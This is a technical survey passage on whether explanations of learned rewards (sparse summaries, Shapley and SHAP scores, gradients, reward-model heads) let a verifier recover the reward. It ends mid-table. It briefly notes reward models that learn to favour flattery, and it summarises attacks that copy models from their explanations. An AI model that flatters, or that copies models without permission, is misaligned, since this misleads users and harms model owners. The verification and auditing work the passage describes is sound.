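There is some reason to expect sparse rewards. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) argue in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that a few factors usually drive people's preferences, as when someone chooses a smartphone mainly for its price, camera and interface. Kutyniok cautions that exact sparsity is often unrealistic and that weaker versions are needed.

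When a reward really is sparse, a verifier can find all its weights without reading them one by one. Suppose exactly one of the 102 weights is non-zero. The verifier numbers the features and asks for the reward of two hypothetical states. In the first, every feature has the value 1. In the second, each feature's value is its number. If the rewards are 6 and 42, the non-zero weight is 6, and it belongs to feature 42/6 = 7.

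Compressed sensing is the study of when this kind of recovery works. Write the measured states as the rows of a table A, so that each column holds one feature's values and the list of measured rewards is Aw. Kutyniok credits the exact condition to Donoho and Elad:

**Theorem.** The measurements Aw determine every k-sparse w among all k-sparse vectors if and only if any 2k columns of A are linearly independent.

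*Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* (2015) gives a short proof. Suppose any 2k columns are independent and two k-sparse vectors v and w have the same measurements. Then A(v − w) = 0, and v − w has at most 2k non-zero entries. This is a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero, so v − w must be zero. Conversely, if some 2k columns are dependent, there is a non-zero vector u with at most 2k non-zero entries and Au = 0. We can split u into a difference v − w of two k-sparse vectors, which then have the same measurements. ∎

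Recovery needs at least 2k measurements, because 2k columns can't be independent with fewer than 2k rows, and a well-chosen set of 2k is enough. For two non-zero weights among 102, that means four measurements. Kutyniok notes, however, that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general. The usual alternative is to find the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which can be computed efficiently and is often also the sparsest. According to Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, a constant multiple of k·log(d/k) random, normally distributed measurements is enough to recover every k-sparse vector with high probability.

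Yao and colleagues prove that sparsity similarly reduces the data needed to learn a reward from people's comparisons. Without sparsity, the best achievable squared error after n comparisons is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features. If only k features matter, it is proportional to k·log(d/k)/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k·log(d/k) is about 46, so the same accuracy takes roughly a twentieth of the comparisons if the constants are similar.

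### Why dense rewards get no guarantee

If the sparsity assumption is wrong, the recovery can fail without warning. Weights of 3 on features 4 and 10 give 3 + 3 = 6 and 12 + 30 = 42, the same two measurements as a single weight of 6 on feature 7. A verifier who assumes that only one weight is non-zero would attribute the reward to feature 7, which has no effect on it.

*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) describes what can still be learned when the measurements don't satisfy the independence condition. If a vector has at most q non-zero entries, the measurements can at best narrow it down to the set of all such vectors that fit them. In the example, only one reward fits if one non-zero weight is allowed, but 5,051 fit if two are allowed, because every pair of features that excludes feature 7 adds another solution.

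A further measurement can expose the mistake, because two different linear rewards almost never agree exactly at a randomly chosen state. However, if the measurements are noisy, the difference may be too small to notice.

*Applications of Compressed Sensing in Communications Networks* (2013) bounds the recovery error for an approximately sparse vector by c·σ/√k, where c is a constant and σ is the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries. (The paper states the bound under an independence condition on the measurements, but the bound needs a stronger condition.) For the robot that photographs rooms, σ is 10 and k is 2, so the bound is about 7.1c. The whole weight vector has a length of only 7.3, so the bound is of little use unless c is small.

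These theorems are even less useful for a sparse summary. It reports k individual weights, so every omitted feature has a column of zeros in the corresponding table A. A column of zeros is linearly dependent by itself, so the independence condition fails for every k. The verifier can still infer that the omitted weights are zero if they know from another source that the reward has at most k non-zero weights. For a dense reward, the verifier learns only that no omitted weight is larger than m.

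### Losing the signs as well

A summary that lists the largest weights as absolute values omits both their signs and the values of the unlisted weights. For the delivery robot, "parcel 6, startled 4" leaves four boxes of possible weights, one for each combination of signs.

If the reward is sparse, measuring combinations of features solves both problems. In the example with one non-zero weight, absolute measurements of 6 and 42 still identify feature 7, and only the sign of its weight is unknown. Wang and Xu (2013) prove more generally, in *Phase Retrieval for Sparse Signals*, that when k is less than d, 2k generic absolute measurements determine every k-sparse real vector up to a global sign, and fewer than 2k never do.

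The proof starts like the one for the complement property. If x and y have the same absolute measurements, each measurement vector a gives either (x − y)·a = 0 or (x + y)·a = 0. Two k-sparse vectors have at most 2k unknown entries between them, and the 2k measurements give 2k equations. Wang and Xu show that for generic measurement vectors these equations hold only if x = y or x = −y, wherever the non-zero entries are and however the equations divide between the two forms.

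As Akçakaya and Tarokh (2013), in *New Conditions for Sparse Phase Retrieval*, point out, signed measurements need the same number. For the robot with 102 features, the minimum numbers are:

| What the verifier knows in advance | Signed measurements | Absolute measurements, up to a global sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 | 203 |
| At most two weights are non-zero | 4 | 4 |

A result for generic designs holds for all but a negligible set of them, so a verifier may want to check a particular design. Ohlsson and Eldar (2013) show in *On Conditions for Uniqueness in Sparse Phase Retrieval* that uniqueness holds if the measurements have the complement property when restricted to every set of 2k features. Random designs with 4k − 1 measurements meet this condition. For two non-zero weights among 102, that means seven measurements, and checking a design directly would involve about 4.2 million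 sets of four features.

Known offsets can also recover the global sign. If the format adds 10 to a score before dropping its sign, a weight of 6 gives 16 and a weight of −6 gives 4. *Phase Retrieval From the Magnitudes of Affine Linear Measurements* (2016) proves that 2k + 1 such measurements is the minimum for recovering every k-sparse vector, including its sign, when k is less than d.

These minimum numbers assume exact measurements. Random designs this close to the minimum become extremely sensitive to errors as k grows, just as they do without sparsity. Akçakaya and Tarokh cite a result that on the order of k·log(d/k) measurements are enough for stable recovery, again the same order as with signed measurements.

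### Features that always occur together

Two features that always have the same value in the data have identical columns, so the independence condition fails even for k = 1. Yao and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and point out that the assumption holds with probability 1 if the data come from a continuous distribution. Data in which pedestrians always appear with dogs don't come from such a distribution.

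The self-driving car's intended weights are −5 for pedestrians and −3 for dogs, but the data can at best determine their sum, −8. The sparsest rewards with this sum put −8 on one feature and 0 on the other, and the data doesn't favour either one. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights doesn't help, because that sum is 8 for (−8, 0), (0, −8) and (−5, −3).

Suppose the car learns (−8, 0) and the summary lists only "pedestrian −8". The summary is faithful, and the car has no reason to stop for a dog without a pedestrian. But a reader who knows that pedestrians and dogs appear together might assume that the entry covers both. If the car had learned the intended weights, the summary would be "pedestrian −5", and the dog's weight could be anywhere between −5 and 5. As in DogWalk, rankings of the training trajectories wouldn't determine its sign.

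A summary can also omit a concern because its weight is split across several features. Suppose the delivery robot detects startled people with four sensors that always go off together, and its reward gives each sensor a weight of −1. The robot still loses 4 for each startled person, but the top-two summary is now "parcel +6, battery +2". Given only that summary, each sensor's weight could be anything from −2 to +2, so the total for startling someone could be anything from −8 to +8.

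To separate such features, the verifier needs to ask about states in which they differ, such as a dog alone on the road.

### What people understand and at what effort

The main reason to shorten explanations is that people have limited attention. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, and note that reducing complexity often conflicts with faithfulness. They add that the right balance depends on the reader. A loan applicant needs a short list of changes that will work, while a scientist may accept a longer list with some false leads to avoid missing a real one. A verifier looking for a hidden flaw in a reward has needs closer to the scientist's.

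*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanation formats in experiments with people. Rewards with more features increased participants' workload and reduced their understanding. Showing the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Abstraction, which groups related features, was the next most effective format. For complex rewards, it also came with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

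Abstraction would suit the robot that photographs rooms, because adding the line "each of 100 rooms +0.1" to its top-two summary makes the explanation exact. If the rooms had different weights and the line gave only their total, the verifier could still work out the value of photographing all the rooms, but not the value of photographing only some of them.

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tested whether two numerical properties of an abstraction predict how people respond to it. Complexity is the amount of information the abstraction keeps about the features. Distortion is the mean squared error when the reward is predicted as well as possible from the abstraction. In one experiment, participants saw a five-by-five grid divided into one to eight regions, with a reward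 between −1 and 1 in each square. Some divisions followed the rewards as closely as possible. Others followed something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position, and had higher distortion at the same complexity.

Participants then ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could through the grid and rated their workload. The table shows the rank correlations for the 45 people whose answers Sanneman and colleagues analysed.

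| Relationship | Randomly placed rewards | Rewards that fall with distance from one square |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

In a second experiment, the reward depended on colour. Distortion again predicted how well people ranked the features, but it didn't significantly predict how well they chose paths. Sanneman and colleagues note that the abstractions in this experiment were harder to visualise.

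The results suggest that a short explanation should keep the information that best predicts the reward. Listing the largest weights can therefore be a poor choice, since a small weight on a feature that varies widely may matter more. A verifier also can't rely on low distortion alone, because distortion is averaged over states. In the random tests of the robot that photographs rooms, leaving out the unlisted weights would add little distortion, yet those weights determine what the robot does when it can plan freely.

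The measures of understanding also demand less than verification does. A person can give a correct ranking without knowing the trade-offs, and can draw a good path in one grid without knowing what the robot would do elsewhere. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) treats similarity of weights and similarity of behaviour as separate components of alignment, based on a factor analysis of another experiment. She also finds that abstractions have to suit the domain, the context and the user.

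People may need more than one kind of explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues split 124 non-experts into four groups, which saw saliency maps, bars showing the types of reward an agent expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. With about 31 people per group, the study could have missed smaller benefits from either explanation alone.

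## Attributions of non-linear rewards

When a reward is a weighted sum, each feature has one weight that applies in every state. Many learned rewards don't have this form. In two of the REVEALE domains, for example, a neural network computed the reward. A feature's effect can then depend on which other features are present, and an attribution reduces that dependence to one number per feature.

The self-driving car gives a small example. Let x be 1 if a dog is on the road and 0 otherwise, let y be the same for a person, and compare two rewards for stopping:

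| On the road | "Dog and person" | "Dog or person" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Dog alone | 0 | 1 |
| Person alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The AND of two yes-or-no features x and y is xy, and their OR is x + y − xy. Neither is a weighted sum of x and y alone, but both are weighted sums of x, y and xy. Every function of yes-or-no features has exactly one such form, called its multilinear form. A verifier could therefore treat the products as extra features and read weights as in the linear case. But d features have 2ᵈ − 1 products, counting each feature on its own as one, and an attribution has only d scores.

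### Shapley attributions

A popular way to produce those scores comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of a joint project. A game gives a worth v(S) to every group S of players, and the empty group is worth 0. The Shapley value of player i among n players, as Kiang (2026), in *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players*, defines it, is

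Shᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i. In other words, the players join one at a time in a random order, and Shᵢ is the average amount that player i adds on joining. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once. The shares add up to the worth of the whole group, interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares in a sum or multiple of games are the same sum or multiple of the shares, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

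To explain a reward, we treat its features as the players. The value v(S) is the reward when only the features in S are present, minus the reward of a baseline state, here the empty road. Suppose the car meets both a dog and a person. Under "dog and person", the dog adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its score is ½. Under "dog or person", it adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its score is again ½. The person also scores ½ under each reward, so both rewards get the attribution (½, ½).

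*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that when a bonus of 1 requires every feature in a set A, each of those features gets a Shapley score of 1/|A|. Shapley attributions therefore split the weight of each product equally among its features. In x + y − xy, x gets 1 from the first term and −½ from the last.

Other methods also give the two rewards the same scores when dogs and people appear together. Both rewards equal 1 in that case, and swapping dogs and people changes neither reward. Any method whose scores add up to the reward and are equal for interchangeable features must therefore give each feature ½.

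The consistent set contains more than these two rewards. The scores add up to v(both), and their difference is v(dog) − v(person). So (½, ½) implies that stopping for both is worth 1 and that stopping for a lone dog is worth the same as stopping for a lone person, but that shared value can be any number. A car that loses 100 points for stopping for either one alone, and gains 1 for stopping for both, has the same attribution as the two cars in the table.

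### What the gradient shows

Gradients do separate the two rewards. When both features are present (x = y = 1), the gradient of xy is (y, x) = (1, 1), and the gradient of x + y − xy is (1 − y, 1 − x) = (0, 0). For a multilinear form, each entry is the reward lost if that feature alone is removed.

Both attributions are zero because the car earns its reward by stopping for either dogs or people, so removing one doesn't change the reward while the other is still there. The zeros are easy to misread as meaning that neither matters.

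Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three meanings of irrelevance that this reading confuses. A feature is globally irrelevant if the function never depends on it, locally irrelevant at a point if the function doesn't depend on it near that point, and pointwise irrelevant if its derivative at the point is zero. Under suitable smoothness conditions, each property implies the next, but not the reverse. With both on the road, the dog is irrelevant only in the pointwise sense, because the derivative 1 − y is 0 at y = 1 but already 0.1 at y = 0.9.

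### How much one attribution leaves open

*Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* observes that two games have the same Shapley value exactly when their difference lies in the null space, the set of games in which every player's Shapley value is zero. The dimension of that set therefore measures how much the Shapley value leaves undetermined about the game.

Once the baseline reward is fixed, a reward on d yes-or-no features has 2ᵈ − 1 free values, one for each other state. The Shapley value maps them linearly to d scores. Every list of d scores is possible, because a weighted sum with weights w gets exactly the scores w when all features are present. The null space therefore has dimension

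2ᵈ − 1 − d.

The number of undetermined dimensions is 1 for two features (the unknown c), 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty. A gradient at the same state, together with the state's reward, gives d + 1 independent numbers, which leaves one dimension fewer. This determines the reward completely for two features but leaves 1,012 dimensions undetermined for ten.

*What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) works out how much more a verifier could learn from other scores for the same state. Semivalues, which include the Shapley value, average what a player adds to each group, with weights that depend only on the group's size. The gradient above is also a semivalue, with all the weight on joining last. Together, a game's semivalues provide d² − d + 1 independent numbers, which is enough for up to three features but not for four or more.

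For an example of what they miss, take four features a, b, c and d, and add this term to any reward:

ab + cd − ac − bd.

Each of the four features gains 1 from one pair and loses 1 from another. Every semivalue weights all pairs equally, so the gains and losses cancel and no feature's score changes. But the reward when only a and b are present rises by 1, and the reward when only a and c are present falls by 1.

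Interaction scores recover what is missing. For two features, the interaction is v(both) − v(dog) − v(person), which is 1 for "dog and person" and −1 for "dog or person". Larger groups have similar scores. If the verifier gets them for every group up to a given size, under every weighting by group size, Fried's formula gives the following counts for ten features:

| Scores available for one state | Independent numbers | Dimensions left open |
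|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | 10 | 1,013 |
| All semivalues | 91 | 932 |
| Interactions of up to 2 features | 336 | 687 |
| Interactions of up to 3 features | 711 | 312 |
| Interactions of up to 4 features | 981 | 42 |
| Interactions of up to 5 features | 1,023 | 0 |

By the last row, the explanation is at least as long as a list of the reward in every state, so it no longer saves the reader any work.

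According to Fried, semivalues cannot fully determine a game because they treat the features equally. A weighted Shapley value splits each product in unequal proportions. If the dog has twice the weight of the person, "dog and person" gets the scores (⅔, ⅓) and "dog or person" gets (⅓, ⅔). Fried proves that the weighted Shapley values for all positive weights together determine the whole game.

How much this matters depends on the reward. In Fried's simulations with ten players, all semivalues together captured over 99% of a game's squared length for games about sharing the cost of an airport runway, 59% for a bonus that requires four particular players, and 9% for a random game. A safety rule such as "stop if there is a child and a ball and no adult" is more like the bonus than the runway games, because it also requires a particular combination.

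### Asking about every state

A verifier can also request explanations of more states. Suppose that for every state s, the scores add up to R(s) − R(s₀), where s₀ is the baseline. This property is called completeness, and the Shapley value has it. Explanations of all the states then determine the whole reward up to the constant R(s₀), however the method divides each total among the features.

For the car, it is enough to also ask for the score when only a dog is on the road. That score is 0 under "dog and person" and 1 under "dog or person". In general it is c, the only number that the attribution (½, ½) does not determine.

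The constant can matter. Knox and colleagues showed that adding the same number to the reward for every step can reverse behaviour in a task that ends, so the explanation should include R(s₀). The result is also only weak evidence in favour of attributions as a format, because the verifier could have got the same information by reading R(s) in each state and ignoring the scores.

"Every state" has to include states that never occur in the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP score of zero at every point where there is data even though the function depends on it. SHAP is a version of the Shapley value that fills in missing features with values from the data instead of a fixed baseline.

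For example, suppose half of the car's training states contain a dog and a person and the other half contain neither. The reward for stopping is 1 if both are present, 0 for a person alone, 0 for an empty road and −1 for a dog alone. The dog raises the reward by 1 if a person is there and lowers it by 1 if not. SHAP fills in the person as present half the time, so these effects cancel and the dog's score is zero in every training state. But in a state with a dog alone, SHAP gives the dog a score of −½.

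The paper fixes this by averaging the sizes of the scores over every combination of the features' individual values. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data independently, which produces lone dogs even though the original data has none. A small average then justifies discarding the feature.

### Why some attributions can do no better than guessing

A verifier can't ask about every state when features such as speed or distance are continuous. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a verifier can learn from an attribution at one state about how the model would respond to a moderate change in a feature.

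Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

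The theorems also require the model class to contain models that behave in any chosen way near the state and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z, can represent such functions. Finally, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the verifier is asking about.

The central result is that for any behaviour near the state and any score for the feature, some model in the class has both. One can see this in models that depend on a single feature, where completeness and linearity force the feature's score to equal the output at the state minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model far from the state changes that average, and therefore the score, without affecting the behaviour nearby.

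Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends only on its speed, the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, and the baseline is standing still. Here are three possible rewards, with straight lines between the points described:

| Reward | Standing still | At 1 m/s | Effect of going slightly faster | Score for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | Increases reward | +1 |
| Peaks at 1.5 when the speed is 0.5 m/s | 0 | 1 | Reduces reward | +1 |
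| Falls to 0.75 at 0.75 m/s, then rises | 5 | 1 | Increases reward | −4 |

The first two rewards have the same score but opposite effects. The first and third behave identically near 1 metre per second, but their scores have opposite signs.

A verifier who sees +1 has to decide whether going faster would increase the reward. Whatever rule they use, if they answer "yes" with probability p, they are right with probability p for the first reward and 1 − p for the second. The smaller of these probabilities is at most ½, so no rule does better than a coin toss in the worse case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for any two behaviours the verifier wants to tell apart, including when the question is whether the output depends on the feature at all.

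This is a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce such models. The paper offers two pieces of evidence that the problem is more common. One is a calculation for models of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. According to the paper, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. This holds only under a further condition, because with n = 2 the signs differ about 29% to 31% of the time for a baseline centred on zero, but only about 2% of the time for a baseline fixed at x = 0.8.

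Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are stronger evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

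### Exceptions to the impossibility theorems

This limit doesn't apply to linear models, because they aren't a rich class, and it applies only partly to nearly linear ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods that are complete for a fixed baseline, give zero to features the model never uses, and respect sums and multiples of models. For a smooth model, it shows that the scores equal the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also change only in proportion to changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. A linear reward has no curvature, so feature i gets exactly wᵢ times its difference from the baseline, and dividing by that difference gives the weight. The "dog and person" reward has curvature because it depends on the two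 features jointly.

The gradient also avoids this limitation when the question is about a small enough change, since it describes exactly how the output responds to such a change. How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient.

Evaluating the model at many nearby inputs is more dependable than using the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output can't change faster than a known rate, random sampling detects sensitivity to a feature with a probability that approaches 1, and never reports sensitivity that isn't there. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect whether a 5% change can move the output by more than 1%, more than 90% of the time. That is practical for a program that can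 query a robot's reward, but not for a person reading explanations one by one.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a broader conclusion by comparing two consistent sets, the functions that match the output at a point and those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other points. If the function is known to be linear, its gradient and output at the point leave only one candidate. But if it may also have wiggles too small to notice in its outputs, a wiggle at the explained point can give the gradient any value, so the gradient no longer rules out anything about the other points.

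SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This holds even if the function is a sum of single-feature trees, for which SHAP correctly reports each feature's contribution. The contribution of a five-minute delivery needn't resemble that of a delivery one second longer. Explanations at any finite number of random points don't help either, because the function can be adjusted in a tiny region around each one. The explanations become informative again if the verifier knows that the function is simple, for example that the tree has limited depth or that the gradient is bounded and can't change too quickly.

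### Recovering a network from its gradients

If the verifier knows the form of the reward and can choose where to ask, gradients can reveal all of it. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks,

f(x) = w₁·max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h·max(A_h·x, 0).

Here h is the number of hidden units, Aᵢ is the list of input weights for unit i, and wᵢ is its output weight. A unit contributes only where Aᵢ·x is positive. The boundaries where units switch on or off divide the input space into cells. Within each cell, the function is linear and its gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units.

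Suppose the delivery robot's reward has two inputs, how many minutes late it is (negative if early) and how many metres too close it is to a person (negative if it has room to spare). It loses 2 for each minute late and 3 for each metre too close, so

R = −2·max(late, 0) − 3·max(close, 0).

The gradient is (0, 0) when the robot is early and at a safe distance, so it shows neither penalty. Along a straight line from there to a state where the robot is late and too close, the gradient changes to (−2, 0) and then to (−2, −3), assuming the robot becomes late before it gets too close. The two jumps are (−2, 0) and (0, −3), one for each hidden unit.

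The algorithm does this for any number of units. It picks a random line and uses binary search to find two nearby points with different gradients. With high probability only one boundary lies between them, so the gradients differ by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ for a single unit. It repeats the search until it has found all h units.

The signs are still undetermined, as they were with absolute attributions. The jump of −2 would also fit a robot that loses 2 for each minute it is early, since its gradient for lateness would go from 2 to 0 instead of from 0 to −2. The algorithm resolves this ambiguity by evaluating the function at 2h suitable points and solving a set of linear equations. In the example, the reward for being one minute early at a safe distance is 0 for the robot penalized for lateness and −2 for the one penalized for earliness.

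The algorithm succeeds with high probability using on the order of h·log h queries, each returning a gradient and a function value. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. It is close to the minimum because the network has h(d + 1) parameters and each query returns only about d numbers. Learning the network from function values alone would take roughly d times as many queries.

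This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they allow functions of unlimited complexity, whereas here the verifier knows that the network has two layers and h hidden units. The verifier also chooses each query based on the earlier ones. If the network has more units than the verifier believes, the search stops too early and the guarantee no longer applies.

The theorem also requires the hidden units' input weight vectors to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. For a reward with four input features, the theorem covers networks with at most four hidden units, far fewer than engineers would normally use. Milli and colleagues therefore also tested a method with no guarantee, which trains a new network to match the observed gradients.

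### Why the parameters stay ambiguous

The algorithm finds a network that computes the same function, but its parameters may be different. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the output, since the order of a sum doesn't matter, and 20 units can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. For example, −2·max(late, 0) equals −1·max(2·late, 0) for every value of lateness.

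The verifier cannot detect these changes from any explanation computed from the function, however many queries it makes. Milli and colleagues remove the scaling ambiguity by assuming each Aᵢ has length 1, and they recover the units only up to their order. Under the theorem's assumptions, scaling and order are the only ambiguities.

Without linear independence, there can be further symmetries. Suppose three units have output weight 1 and their input weights satisfy A₁ + A₂ + A₃ = 0. Reversing the signs of all three sets of input weights swaps where each unit is on and off, but leaves the reward unchanged everywhere, because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z for each unit and the three values of z add up to zero.

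This ambiguity is harmless for a verifier, because the agent's behaviour depends on the reward it receives in each state and not on how the network computes it. The parameters matter only to someone who wants to edit the network or interpret individual units. A linear reward does not have this ambiguity as long as the features can vary independently, because two different weight vectors then give different rewards in some state.

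### What later work has recovered

Most work on recovering models from explanations treats it as a security risk, since a company that explains its model may be helping others copy it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which try to copy the model. A verifier can use the same methods with permission.

Gradients remain among the most revealing explanations. The survey reports that Milli and colleagues copied a small image classifier to 95% accuracy on handwritten digits with ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Miura and colleagues later copied a larger classifier without any of its training data. They needed 2.5 million queries to reach about 81% accuracy with gradients, an eighth as many as the same kind of attack needed without gradients.

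Later work achieved exact recovery from other explanation formats. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have changed the decision, which locates a point on or near the boundary between two outcomes. Khouna and colleagues used locally optimal counterfactuals to recover decision trees and random forests exactly. Otto and colleagues recovered linear classifiers exactly with a few targeted queries, assuming that the counterfactuals are exact.

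SHAP and LIME have been less powerful. An earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues used them mainly to choose which features to vary in the next query. This worked well for simple models of tabular data, including a logistic regression that took 100 queries, but pixel-level explanations of images were not informative enough.

Many of these studies measure how often the copy agrees with the original on ordinary test data, which is a weaker standard than recovering the function. Aïvodji and colleagues reached about 93% agreement on census data with 1,000 counterfactual queries, but the remaining 7% could include the cases a verifier cares about most. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a copy can agree closely with the original on natural data and still miss whole branches of a decision tree. They recommend also testing the copy, as Khouna and colleagues did, on inputs drawn evenly from the whole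 input space, which for the self-driving car would include dogs on their own.

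## Explanations of the rewards behind language models

The delivery robot's reward depends on named features, such as minutes and startled people. Nobody can list the features that make an answer to an arbitrary question good, so developers of language models have a neural network learn the features along with the reward. These learned features are long lists of unnamed numbers, so an explanation has to give their meaning as well as their weights.

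### Reward models and inferred objectives

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as direct encodings of human value judgements. Developers train them on people's choices between responses. A common method, described in *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), fits the Boltzmann model from earlier sections with β = 1. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn on OpenAI's alignment blog that the training data is large and noisy, so a reward model can also learn to favour flattery or a superficial style.

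Developers then train the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from its earlier version. If π₀ is the earlier version and β now sets the penalty for moving away from it, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If training doubles the odds of response A against response B, for example, the reward of A must be higher by β·log 2, or about 0.69β.

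An inferred objective is a reward that would explain how training changed a language model's writing. To find one, the auditor has only what the model writes before and after training. A reward model returns a definite number for any input the auditor gives it, but an inferred objective is a hypothesis, since the trained language model may not contain a reward at all and its training may have stopped well short of the best policy.

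The model's behaviour also doesn't determine the level of the reward. Adding the same amount f(x) to the reward for every response to a prompt changes Z(x) but not the behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that this is the only ambiguity for their method when β is set to 1. An auditor who doesn't know β can recover r only up to this shift and a positive scale factor.

### Weights on learned features

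The last step of a reward model is often linear. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers φ(x, y), often thousands long, and the reward is w·φ(x, y) plus a constant. A list of the weights w looks like the signed-weights format, which completely determines a linear reward when the features are known.

With learned features, w can change completely while the reward stays the same. Take any invertible matrix A, replace φ by Aφ and replace w by (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

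((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w·φ,

so every response keeps its reward. Suppose one network computes the delivery robot's minutes m and startled people s, while another computes m and m + s. Since

−m − 4s = 3m − 4(m + s),

the first network has weights (−1, −4) and the second has weights (3, −4). The two rewards are identical, but a reader who knows only that the first feature is "minutes" would conclude that the second robot likes to take its time.

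For any two non-zero weight vectors, some invertible matrix turns one into the other. Without agreed features, the weights therefore identify only whether the reward is constant. Absolute attributions, rankings and sparse summaries of w are just as arbitrary. For example, if the reward itself is chosen as a feature, the summary needs only one entry.

The choice of features doesn't affect the reward of a response, the difference in reward between two responses, or the correlation between two scores across a set of responses. A saved network has a fixed φ and therefore a fixed w, but the verifier still has to find out what each entry of φ measures.

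### Heads with labels

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, tries to supply the missing names. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), it scores a response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which come from eight datasets. Each score comes from a "head", a linear function of features that a frozen language model computes. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much each head counts. Apart from a final correction, the reward is

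r(x, y) = Σ gₖ(x)·(wₖ·φ(x, y)),

where the 19 shares gₖ(x) add up to one.

The effective weight vector, Σ gₖ(x)wₖ, therefore changes from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, uses the plain average of the 19 heads as an approximation and warns that treating any single direction as exact would be misleading. A verifier who learns that helpfulness counts for half the score on a cooking question can't assume the same for a medical one.

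The labels help only if each head measures the quality it is labeled with. An independent audit of ArmoRM first checked how often each head gave the higher score to the response people had chosen. Only one of the 19 heads reached the audit's 65% threshold on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers, but 17 reached it on RewardBench, whose pairs each target a particular skill.

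Neither result tests the labels directly. A verbosity head should give the wordier answer a higher score whether or not people like long answers. If people usually chose the shorter answer, a perfect verbosity head would agree with their choices less than 50% of the time. Similarly, part of hh-rlhf records which answer was less harmful, and refusing a request is often harmless but unhelpful, so the preferred answer there may be the less helpful one.

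The audit's last test was better suited to the question. It used HelpSteer2, in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities that have the same names as ArmoRM heads. The test used pairs of answers that differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others.

| Head | Agreement with choices in hh-rlhf | Agreement with ratings in targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|
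| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
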